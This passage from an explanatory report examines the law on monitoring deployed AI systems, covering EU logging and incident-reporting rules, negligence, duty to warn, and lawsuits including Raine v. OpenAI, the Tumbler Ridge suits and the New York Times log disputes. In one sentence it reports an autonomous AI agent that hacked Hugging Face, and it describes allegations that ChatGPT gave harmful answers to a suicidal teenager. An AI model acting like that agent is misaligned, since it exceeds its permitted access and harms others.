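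The AI Act sets deadlines of 15, ten and two days for reporting serious incidents, the same as those in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. To avoid double reporting, the Act will require makers of high-risk AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What must be logged | How long records are kept | What is reported, and when | Who may inspect | What the public sees |
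|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (Annex III uses from December 2027) | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Logs: at least six months | Serious incidents: 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | An entry for most Annex III systems in an EU database, but no logs |
| EU, models with systemic risk (in force) | No fixed log; the Code suggests log analysis | Incident records: five years under the Code | Serious incidents: two to 15 days under the Code | The AI Office | Summaries of safety documents, where needed |
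| California SB 53 (in force) | No log of ordinary use | Full versions of redacted documents: five years | Critical safety incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No general right to inspect logs | Safety frameworks and, from 2027, an anonymised yearly summary of incidents |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | No log of ordinary use | No set period for such logs | New York: critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Illinois: an independent auditor every year from 2028 | New York: safety frameworks |
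| US medical devices (in force) | Events that may need a report | Two years, or the device's expected life if longer | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions: 30 days, or five working days if urgent | The FDA | Most reports, in a searchable database |

Only the first and last rows cover the everyday performance of ordinary systems, and the first is still pending for every AI system.

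### Is the housing-benefit assistant high-risk?

Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Caseworkers decide on the claims that the housing assistant pre-sorts, so the agency might argue that the assistant itself decides nothing.

That argument would probably fail, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not change a system's class, which depends on its intended purpose. A provider can treat a system as exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never if it profiles people. A system that only checks whether a claim includes a payslip might be exempt, but one that ranks claims by how likely they are to succeed would not be, because the ranking affects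 how caseworkers examine each claim and probably counts as profiling.

Under the draft guidelines, linked components count as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The chatbot's advice can therefore be exempt only if it is genuinely separable from the sorting and does not feed into the examination of a claim. Because the chatbot fetches applicants' files and passes on what they type, the agency should assume that the whole system is high-risk. If the agency still claims an exemption, it must document its reasons and register the system.

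The assistant was in service before December 2027, so the agency may have until 2 August 2030 to comply. That grace period ends early if the system's design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. The amendments do not specify whether a new model snapshot counts as a significant change, and the agency's vendor can replace the snapshot several times a year. Preparing to comply by December 2027 would be safer.

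### Who keeps which log

The agency built the assistant and runs it under its own name, so it is both the provider and the deployer of the high-risk system and has all the duties in Articles 12, 19, 26, 72 and 73. If the agency had bought a finished assistant that a software company sold under the company's name, that company would be the provider and would have to write the monitoring plan and report incidents.

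As provider and deployer, the agency must keep the assistant's log for at least six months. It promises applicants in its notice that it will keep the log for 12 months, which the rules allow if it can justify the longer period under data protection law. The vendor provides a general-purpose model, so the six-month rule does not apply to its copy of the conversations, which it deletes after 30 days.

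The agency also needs information that only the vendor has, such as the date of each new snapshot. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Since the 2026 amendments, breaching this duty can lead to a fine, which strengthens a small agency's position in negotiations.

The national market surveillance authority would supervise the agency, because the AI Office is responsible only when the same company or group of companies develops both the model and the system. The authority can demand the log and the monitoring plan. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so in some countries the agency may face orders but no fine.

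### The day a serious fault is found

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply. On day 0, a new snapshot begins telling some separated parents that they cannot claim. Staff discover the error on day 20, after 300 applicants have received the wrong advice.

This may not be a serious incident under Article 73. Nobody has died, and a lost benefit payment is not clearly "serious harm to property". If the error mostly affected Somali speakers, it could breach EU law against ethnic discrimination in social protection, and the agency would have to report it as an infringement of fundamental rights. If it affected everyone equally, Article 73 might not apply, even if just as many families were in arrears. The agency might still have to inform the authority under Article 20, which covers systems that put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

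Because the deadline is short and the classification uncertain, the agency should prepare a report while it investigates. On day 20 it should do the following:

1. Send all questions from separated parents to caseworkers, so that the assistant stops giving the wrong advice.
2. Suspend the deletion of logs and ask the vendor to do the same. The vendor's copies of the first conversations will disappear on day 30.
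3. Ask the vendor to keep the faulty snapshot available. Article 73 forbids investigations that alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider informs the authorities first.
4. Record who learned of the fault and at what time, since the reporting period starts then.
5. Send the authority an incomplete first report if a serious incident seems likely, and name the missing facts.
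6. Find the 300 applicants in the log and start correcting the advice.

Article 73 does not require the last step. If the agency used the full 15 days, its report would arrive on day 35, and the authority would have until day 42 to act. An applicant who received the wrong advice on day 0 and had a month to appeal would have run out of time around day 30. The agency therefore has to contact her without waiting for the regulator.

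## Liability for what monitoring saw, missed or promised

If a correction reaches an applicant after her time to appeal has run out, she may sue the agency for what she lost. Her lawyer can argue that the agency monitored the assistant too little, that it knew about the fault and didn't act, or that it made misleading claims about its checks. (The privacy suits described earlier make the opposite complaint, that a company monitored too much.)

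### The four parts of negligence

Suits over weak monitoring or a failure to act usually allege negligence, which is careless conduct that harms someone. In common-law countries such as Canada and the United States, the person suing has to prove four things:

| Part | What the applicant must show | How monitoring bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The agency had to take care to protect people like her | Earlier flags can show that the agency could foresee the harm |
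| Breach | It took less care than a reasonable agency would have | Coverage, recall and review times show how much care it took |
| Causation | Proper care would probably have prevented her loss | Timestamps show whether a correction could have reached her in time |
| Damage | She suffered a loss that the law compensates | The log shows what advice she received |

Other legal systems use similar elements, and many have special rules for suing public bodies.

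A duty of care can be hard to establish when the loss is purely financial, but courts often recognise one when somebody reasonably relies on another's advice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline negligent and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages.

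Causation depends on details that only good records show. Suppose the agency's detector never examined the applicant's conversation, and its reviewers had a five-week backlog at the time. Even if the detector had flagged the conversation immediately, the correction would have come after her one-month deadline. The gap in coverage therefore didn't cause her loss, though the backlog may have.

### Too little monitoring

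A well-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which was itself about a lack of monitoring. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, was holed and sank. The employee who should have been on board had been away for 21 hours, and tugs nearby could have pumped out the water if he had raised the alarm. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if

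B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss.

Suppose the housing agency could spend €200,000 a year on extra review. Without it, the agency expects 20 applicants a year to lose €15,000 each because of wrong advice that its monitoring missed. The expected loss is 20 × €15,000 = €300,000, €100,000 more than the review costs. By this test, the agency is careless if it does not pay for the review.

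This assumes that the extra review would prevent all 20 losses. If it finds 80% of the cases and the agency corrects 80% of those in time, the review prevents only 64% of the losses, worth €192,000. The agency could then decline to pay €200,000 for it without failing the test. To break even, the review has to prevent two thirds of the losses.

The figure of 20 is also uncertain. In its June report, the agency estimated that it missed 13 harmful conversations a day, with a range of 2 to 47. If serious losses vary in proportion, there could be 3 to 72 a year, and the expected loss would be about €46,000 to €1.1 million. The cost of the extra review is well inside that range.

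Courts seldom calculate like this. They rarely have reliable figures for the probability, and many people would object to putting a price on the loss of a home. Hand wrote two years later that only the cost of care can ever be estimated in numbers, and that even this is often impossible. Judges and juries usually ask what a reasonably careful organisation would have done, and look for guidance in laws, professional standards and common practice.

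There is little such guidance for AI monitoring. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets no minimum recall. A court could compare the agency with similar deployers, but following common practice would not fully protect it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held the two tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

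### Knowledge without action: *Raine v. OpenAI*

An organisation is in a weaker position if its monitoring found the danger. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that his decline followed a pattern that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped".

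The complaint gives unusually detailed monitoring figures. According to Tech Policy Press, the parents allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. On those figures, a company that sent only messages scoring above 90% to a human reviewer would still have had 23 to review.

They also allege that the detector missed the last image Adam sent, which showed preparations for his death. It scored the image 0% for self-harm risk, Courthouse News reports, although ChatGPT had months of context by then. If these figures are right, the monitoring produced warnings that led to no effective action and also missed one of the clearest signs. These two failures need different remedies, since a better image detector would not have helped with the 377 earlier flags.

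The law is unsettled on whether a company "knows" an automated score that no employee has read. The parents can still argue negligence on the ground that OpenAI should have known, so the question matters more for punitive damages, which usually require proof of something worse than carelessness.

The parents later added an allegation that, two months before Adam died, OpenAI weakened the self-harm rules in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, 2025).

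OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it argued that ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had violated the company's terms by getting around the safeguards. Fortune (2025) describes the family's account that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Both accounts could be accurate, because someone who sends thousands of messages can receive a hundred referrals and still not get one when they most need it.

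Some AI companies have also argued that the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. In an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a judge rejected this argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the company was liable. No verdict in *Raine* had been reported by early December 2026.

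### The Tumbler Ridge suits

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, people as well as software are said to have detected warning signs. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (The Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company considered alerting the police at the time but did not. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

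The wounded girl's parents sued in March. In April, Edelson PC (2026), a law firm for the victims, filed seven suits in a federal court in California, with claims including negligence, product liability and aiding and abetting. Another 30 suits followed on 2 September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province itself sued later that month.

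The two sides agree that OpenAI identified the account and did not call the police. They disagree about how the company reached that decision:

| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers conclude? | The threat was credible, and the company should tell the police | Its teams apply referral standards to "really difficult and complex situations" |
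| Who decided? | The global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the reviewers, and chief executive Sam Altman approved | The head of global affairs had no part in the original decision |
| Why? | To protect OpenAI's image | Political and public-relations factors played no role |

Some of these allegations are made "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe them but cannot yet prove them. A record of who reviewed the case, what they recommended and who made the final decision could settle much of the dispute.

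Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but his apology doesn't settle whether the law required OpenAI to do so. In September, the company asked the US court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, mental-health care, gun rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

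The main reported ruling so far concerns access to the evidence. On 3 December, a federal judge refused to keep most of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except for parts such as advice on weapons. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her calling ChatGPT's answers to a self-described minor with mental health problems "a central issue in these cases".

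Her remark points to a second basis for liability. The plaintiffs complain about both OpenAI's silence and what its product told the shooter. Courts are generally more willing to hold a company responsible for harm its own product contributed to than for failing to stop someone else, so the plaintiffs could win on the product's answers even if they lose on OpenAI's failure to call.

### Is there a duty to warn?

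Common-law courts do not usually require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the man and then released him. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

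The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI was in a similar position. ChatGPT's users confide in it, and OpenAI employs people trained to assess threats. According to the complaints, those people found a specific threat to real people. Making a phone call would have been a very small burden compared with the loss of eight lives.

But a therapist knows the patient, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read text from someone they had never met, who may have been writing fiction. It may also matter whether the conversations identified a victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old boy. The court found that the county had no duty to warn, because the threat did not identify a specific victim. If the court in the Tumbler Ridge cases applies Canadian law, neither Californian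 precedent binds it.

OpenAI makes a broader argument in the suit over the Florida State University shooting, denying that it had any duty to warn. It has also relied on free speech, a defence that the widow of one of the victims disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

A broad duty to warn would produce many false alarms. Suppose ten of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. The company's detectors and reviewers identify nine of them but also wrongly flag one in 100,000 of the other users. The police receive 1,009 reports, of which nine are correct. The other thousand could send police to the doors of novelists, teenagers making bad jokes and people in a mental health crisis. Some people might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, even when it would have encouraged them to get help.

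This is a good argument against reporting every flag, but a weaker one against reporting the few cases that trained reviewers consider credible and specific. If better review cut the false alarms from 1,000 to 20, almost a third of the reports would be correct. A duty to report only those cases seems defensible, provided a company can't avoid it by employing no reviewers.

A company can also take on a duty voluntarily, by promising protection that others rely on. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It published this after the shooting, and its earlier statement on police referrals, from August 2025, came after it had banned the account. The victims would therefore struggle to argue that anyone relied on these promises in June 2025, but victims of a later attack might find reliance easier to argue.

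Even if there was a duty, the plaintiffs must prove causation. British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiffs must show that the call would probably have prevented the attack, so a 40% chance would normally not be enough. The eight months between the ban and the shooting would have given the police more time to act, but also make it harder to know what would have happened.

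### Misleading claims of safety

US states can sue a company for deceiving consumers, usually without having to prove negligence. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Bond reports that the state accuses the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, and of failing to warn users that it could be dangerous.

Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states cite violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, among other things. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

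Neither charge is primarily about monitoring. The alleged façade of safety includes OpenAI's nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the age ratings of its app. Monitoring results could still become important evidence. If OpenAI's detectors found frequent harm while the company advertised ChatGPT as safe, that would help the states. If the detectors found little harm, OpenAI could cite that in its defence, though the states could then ask how much the detectors missed.

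Iowa has a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and the states cite the agent that hacked Hugging Face. On this claim, a court might directly ask whether OpenAI monitored its agents closely enough.

In an earlier case, from 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools, of making false claims about how well they detect weapons. In one school, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. The scanners had also flagged harmless objects, so the dispute was in effect about both recall and precision. In the settlement, Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts and not to make unsupported claims.

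The same reasoning could apply to claims about AI monitoring, even true ones. If the housing agency advertised its 99% coverage while knowing that its detector caught few of the harmful conversations, the claim could mislead applicants.

A cautious lawyer might respond by replacing "we monitor 99.9% of traffic", which a single audit can disprove, with "we take safety seriously", which is almost impossible to disprove. To counter this, courts and regulators would have to require evidence for vague assurances too. A company can also reduce its risk by publishing the uncertainty along with the number, as the agency does in its June report.

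### The incentive not to look

Closer monitoring can expose a company to more blame later, because the company knows more. OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University case is that it could not have known the attacker's plans. That defence would be hard to use over Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's own monitoring found the account.

The effect can be large. Suppose the housing assistant makes 100 serious mistakes a year, each costing an applicant €15,000. Without a detector, only 10% of the affected applicants can prove that the agency was at fault. The agency considers a detector that would find 80 of the mistakes, of which the agency would correct 60 in time and 20 too late. 90% of the applicants affected by those 20 would win in court, because the log would show that the agency knew about the mistakes.

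| | No detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who lose money | 100 | 40 |
| Successful claims over mistakes found too late | 0 | 18 of 20 |
| Successful claims over mistakes never found | 10 of 100 | 2 of 20 |
| Damages | €150,000 | €300,000 |

The detector protects 60 applicants but doubles what the agency pays.

There is some evidence that juries punish companies for studying risks. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi gave invented cases about a carmaker to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. The participants tended to favour higher punitive damages if the company had weighed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement than if it had not. The experiment tested reactions to cost-benefit analysis, and jurors may be more lenient towards a company that searches for mistakes in order to fix them.

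One reply is to hold organisations liable for what they should have known. Suppose the agency had no detector, and half of the 100 applicants could win by showing that reasonable monitoring would have caught the mistake. The agency would then pay €750,000. With the detector, it would still pay about €300,000, assuming the court considered the detector reasonable. Leaving aside the cost of the detector, the agency saves money by having one if more than 20% of applicants could otherwise win.

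This reply works only if applicants can prove what better monitoring would have found. That is difficult without accepted standards for recall, and harder if the agency kept no log.

Strict liability avoids part of the difficulty, because the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. New EU product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect it never noticed. But the rules compensate for death, injury and damage to property or data, not for a lost housing benefit.

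Another reply is to protect people who report problems. US pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA since the 1970s, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly prevent courts from treating an incident report as an admission of fault. But if the protection also covered the underlying logs, a company could hide evidence by attaching it to a report. US patient safety law offers a useful model, since it protects the analyses that hospitals prepare for safety organisations but not the patients' original medical records.

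A safe harbour goes further by shielding an organisation that meets certain conditions. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to companies that discover their own violations through testing, for example by attacking their own systems. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence doesn't affect an injured person's negligence claim.

The history of online services shows the risk of making such protection too broad. In 1991, a US court found CompuServe not liable for a defamatory newsletter on its service, because it had not reviewed the content and did not know about it. In 1995, another court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. In 1996, Congress removed this penalty for screening with Section 230, which protects services from most liability for what users post. Courts then applied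 the protection even to services that knew about harmful posts and left them up. Lawyers now dispute whether it covers text that a company's own model writes.

A safe harbour for AI monitoring should therefore protect organisations that look for mistakes, but not if they fail to act on what they find. It could require an outside test of recall, a deadline for correcting mistakes and compensation for mistakes corrected too late. The agency would then still owe money to the 20 applicants it reached late, but it could be spared fines or punitive damages because it had found them.

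A duty to warn that applies only to threats a company actually knows about creates a similar problem, because the company can avoid the duty by not looking. US law already works this way for child abuse images. Online providers must report those they learn of but don't have to search for them, which protects users from compulsory surveillance. For violent threats, lawmakers could require large chatbot companies to have a basic detector and trained reviewers, and limit referrals to credible and specific threats. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that the only people examining safety systems are those who profit from them, which is a reason to have someone outside the company check the detector.

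### When developer and deployer each see half the record

OpenAI developed, hosted and deployed ChatGPT, so it can hardly blame another company's monitoring in *Raine* or the Tumbler Ridge cases. Responsibility is harder to assign when a deployer builds on someone else's model.

In the case of the faulty snapshot that told separated parents they could not claim, the vendor knows what it changed and may have complaints from other customers, while the agency sees the refused and abandoned claims. After the loss, each can argue that the other was better placed to notice the error.

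The messages between them then help determine who is to blame. If the vendor warned the agency on day 3 and nobody opened the email until day 20, most of the blame would probably fall on the agency. If five other customers had reported the same fault and the vendor told nobody, more of the blame would fall on the vendor. Both therefore have a reason to record every warning they send and receive.

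How a court divides the damages also affects the applicant. Suppose it finds the vendor 60% and the agency 40% responsible for her €15,000 loss. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from the agency, which then has to recover €9,000 from the vendor. If each pays only its own share, she gets €6,000 from the agency and has to pursue the vendor for the rest. The second rule is harder on her because the evidence against the vendor is mostly in records she has never seen.

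A contract can shift the cost again. If 20 applicants lose €15,000 each, the vendor's 60% share of the €300,000 total is €180,000. But if the applicants collect everything from the agency, and the contract caps the vendor's liability to the agency at €50,000, the agency pays the other €250,000. A small agency may have to accept such a cap, but it should at least ask for an exception for faults that the vendor knew about and did not disclose. The exception would also give the vendor a reason to tell the agency what its monitoring finds.

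Threats of violence need a faster arrangement. If an applicant types a threat against a caseworker, the vendor's safety check may flag it while the agency's detector misses it. The vendor knows the applicant only by a code. The agency could identify both her and the caseworker, but it hasn't seen the flag. The contract should state who contacts whom, within how many minutes, and who decides whether to call the police.

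## Monitoring records as evidence in court

Suppose that in March the housing assistant wrongly told an applicant that she could not claim. She fell behind on her rent and lost her home in August, and her lawyer wrote to the agency in November. The vendor deleted its copy of the conversation in April, but the agency keeps its own for 12 months. Her case may depend on whether the agency must keep preserving that copy, whether she can make the agency hand it over, and what a court may conclude if it is gone.

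### Which losses the new EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, sets the new strict liability rules for software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

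The housing assistant predates the new rules, but an update could bring it under them, because a substantially modified product counts as new from the day of the change. A new model snapshot might be a substantial modification if it raises the risk and changes the assistant's performance in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee. The agency's record of snapshot dates could therefore help establish which law applies.

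The Directive compensates people for only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Lost money alone, such as the applicant's missed benefit, does not count, and neither does a privacy breach or discrimination by itself. The applicant can still sue for negligence or under national rules on public bodies. If losing her home caused depression that a doctor certified, she could try to claim for treatment and lost earnings.

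The agency could also argue that the assistant's answer was only information. According to the European Union's introductory notes to the Directive, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book, for example. She would reply that defective software produced the answer. The Directive does not settle which of them is right.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

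A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents. The applicant's lawyer could therefore ask for her conversation and for a table of every answer that the same snapshot gave to separated parents.

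She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes some of this in certain situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant does not disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
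| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

The last one matters most for AI. If the log shows that the assistant misinformed 300 separated parents after an update and none before it, a defect is likely, even if nobody can identify its cause in the model. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to explain how the AI system works.

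The first presumption applies only to evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it does not cover a log that the agency deleted a year ago. The Directive contains no general duty to keep records for a future lawsuit. An agency that deletes everything after 30 days could therefore be better off than one that keeps its log and refuses to hand it over.

Other rules close part of this gap. A product that lacks legally required logging breaks a safety rule, which can trigger the second presumption. But the AI Act's logging duties for systems like the assistant start only in December 2027, and an agency that deletes its log after six months can still comply with them. National law may also help. In Germany, if one side destroys a document to keep it from the other, the court can accept the other side's account of what it contained.

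A manufacturer gains little under the Directive by not looking for defects. It can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available at the time was not enough to discover the defect, but its own lack of knowledge is not a defence. It also cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after release if the cause was a software update under its control.

### National laws are late

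Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 had drafts, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress.

Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to a press release of 9 October, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, the consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent parliament a bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

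If a country is late in passing the new law, its courts keep applying the old one, interpreting it as far as possible in line with the Directive. A claimant generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, but she can sometimes rely on its clear provisions against a public body, so the housing agency could face the new rules before its vendor does.

National laws may also differ. Reed Smith points out that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. The Directive does not expressly allow such differences, so courts may have to decide whether they are lawful.

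### Discovery and lost records in the United States

In US federal courts, the parties exchange evidence before trial in a process called discovery. Each side can demand documents and data that are relevant and proportionate to the case, and can question the other side's representatives under oath. Unlike under the Directive, a claimant does not have to present evidence first, although the court can dismiss a complaint whose allegations are too weak.

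An organisation must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a New York judge held that the organisation must then suspend routine deletion of those records, which is called a litigation hold or legal hold. It does not have to keep every document it owns.

Monitoring can trigger this duty. If the housing agency were in the United States and discovered through monitoring that its assistant had misinformed 300 applicants, it would have reason to expect claims that day, months before the first lawyer's letter.

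Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records. It applies if an organisation should have preserved a record, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. What the court may do then depends on the consequences and the motive:

| What the court finds | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The loss harmed the other side's case | Order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as barring the use of an incomplete record |
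| The organisation intended to deprive the other side of the record | Presume that the record was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against the organisation |

A court draws an adverse inference when it presumes that a missing record was unfavourable. Under Rule 37(e), even gross carelessness is not enough to justify one. If deletion continued because nobody told the engineers to stop it, the agency would face only the milder measures. The EU presumption does not require bad intent, but it applies only if the evidence still exists.

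If an organisation disobeys a court's discovery order, Rule 37(b) lets the court treat disputed facts as proven without first finding that the organisation meant to deprive anyone of evidence.

### Why legal privilege rarely covers safety reviews

Legal privilege lets an organisation withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. It does not protect the facts discussed in them, as the US Supreme Court made clear in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). For example, privilege may cover an engineer's email asking a lawyer about a missed flag, but it does not cover the flag itself.

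A separate US rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, its outside lawyers directed a security firm's investigation. In 2020, a federal court still ordered the bank to hand over the firm's report. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

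Organisations sometimes win such disputes. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), an appeals court let a company withhold records of an internal fraud investigation because obtaining legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes. A weekly review of flagged conversations would probably fail that test, since the agency would conduct the review even if nobody sued.

Sending every review through a lawyer might strengthen a claim to privilege, but it would slow the reviews and could keep engineers from learning what went wrong. A better approach is to accept that routine reviews may become evidence and to keep legal assessments in separate documents. Reed Smith warns that many EU member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged.

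### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times litigation

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles.

Early in 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all its logs. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited users' wishes and privacy laws but did not commit to keeping those conversations. On 13 May, she ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users had requested deletion or privacy laws required it (Wang, 2025). Three days later, she declined to reconsider. The duty to keep new conversations ended that autumn, but OpenAI had to retain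 what it had already saved.

The dispute then moved from whether OpenAI had to keep the logs to whether it had to hand them over. On 5 January 2026, a district judge rejected OpenAI's objections to handing over 20 million de-identified conversations (Belanger, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, 2026). In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

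On 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and that some deletions continued after the preservation order. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs efficiently, although a company witness's second deposition in April revealed that it could and already had. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million, find that the logs show systematic copying, and instruct the jury accordingly.

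OpenAI has previously denied wrongdoing in the case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December. On 2 November, the parties were also still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The argument over the sample matters for any monitoring log, because a large sample cannot make up for missing records. Suppose the housing agency has lost 10% of its conversations, and harmful advice was ten times as common in the lost conversations as in the surviving ones. If 0.1% of the surviving conversations contain harmful advice, the true share is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%. A random sample of the surviving conversations would give an estimate of about half that, whether it contained 20,000 conversations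 or 20 million.

The orders establish that logs a company keeps for its own purposes can become evidence in a dispute unrelated to safety. They leave open whether a court would also order the company to produce its detectors' flags and reviewers' notes. The News Plaintiffs asked for OpenAI's internal analyses from after the lawsuit began, or at least a list of those it considered privileged. The court refused but left them free to ask again.

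An organisation should also be careful about telling a court that it cannot do something. If the housing agency's detector scans every conversation for fraud, a judge will want to know why it cannot also scan them for one wrong sentence about separated parents.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance on drove through a stop sign in Florida at about 100 km/h while the driver reached for his phone. It hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend.

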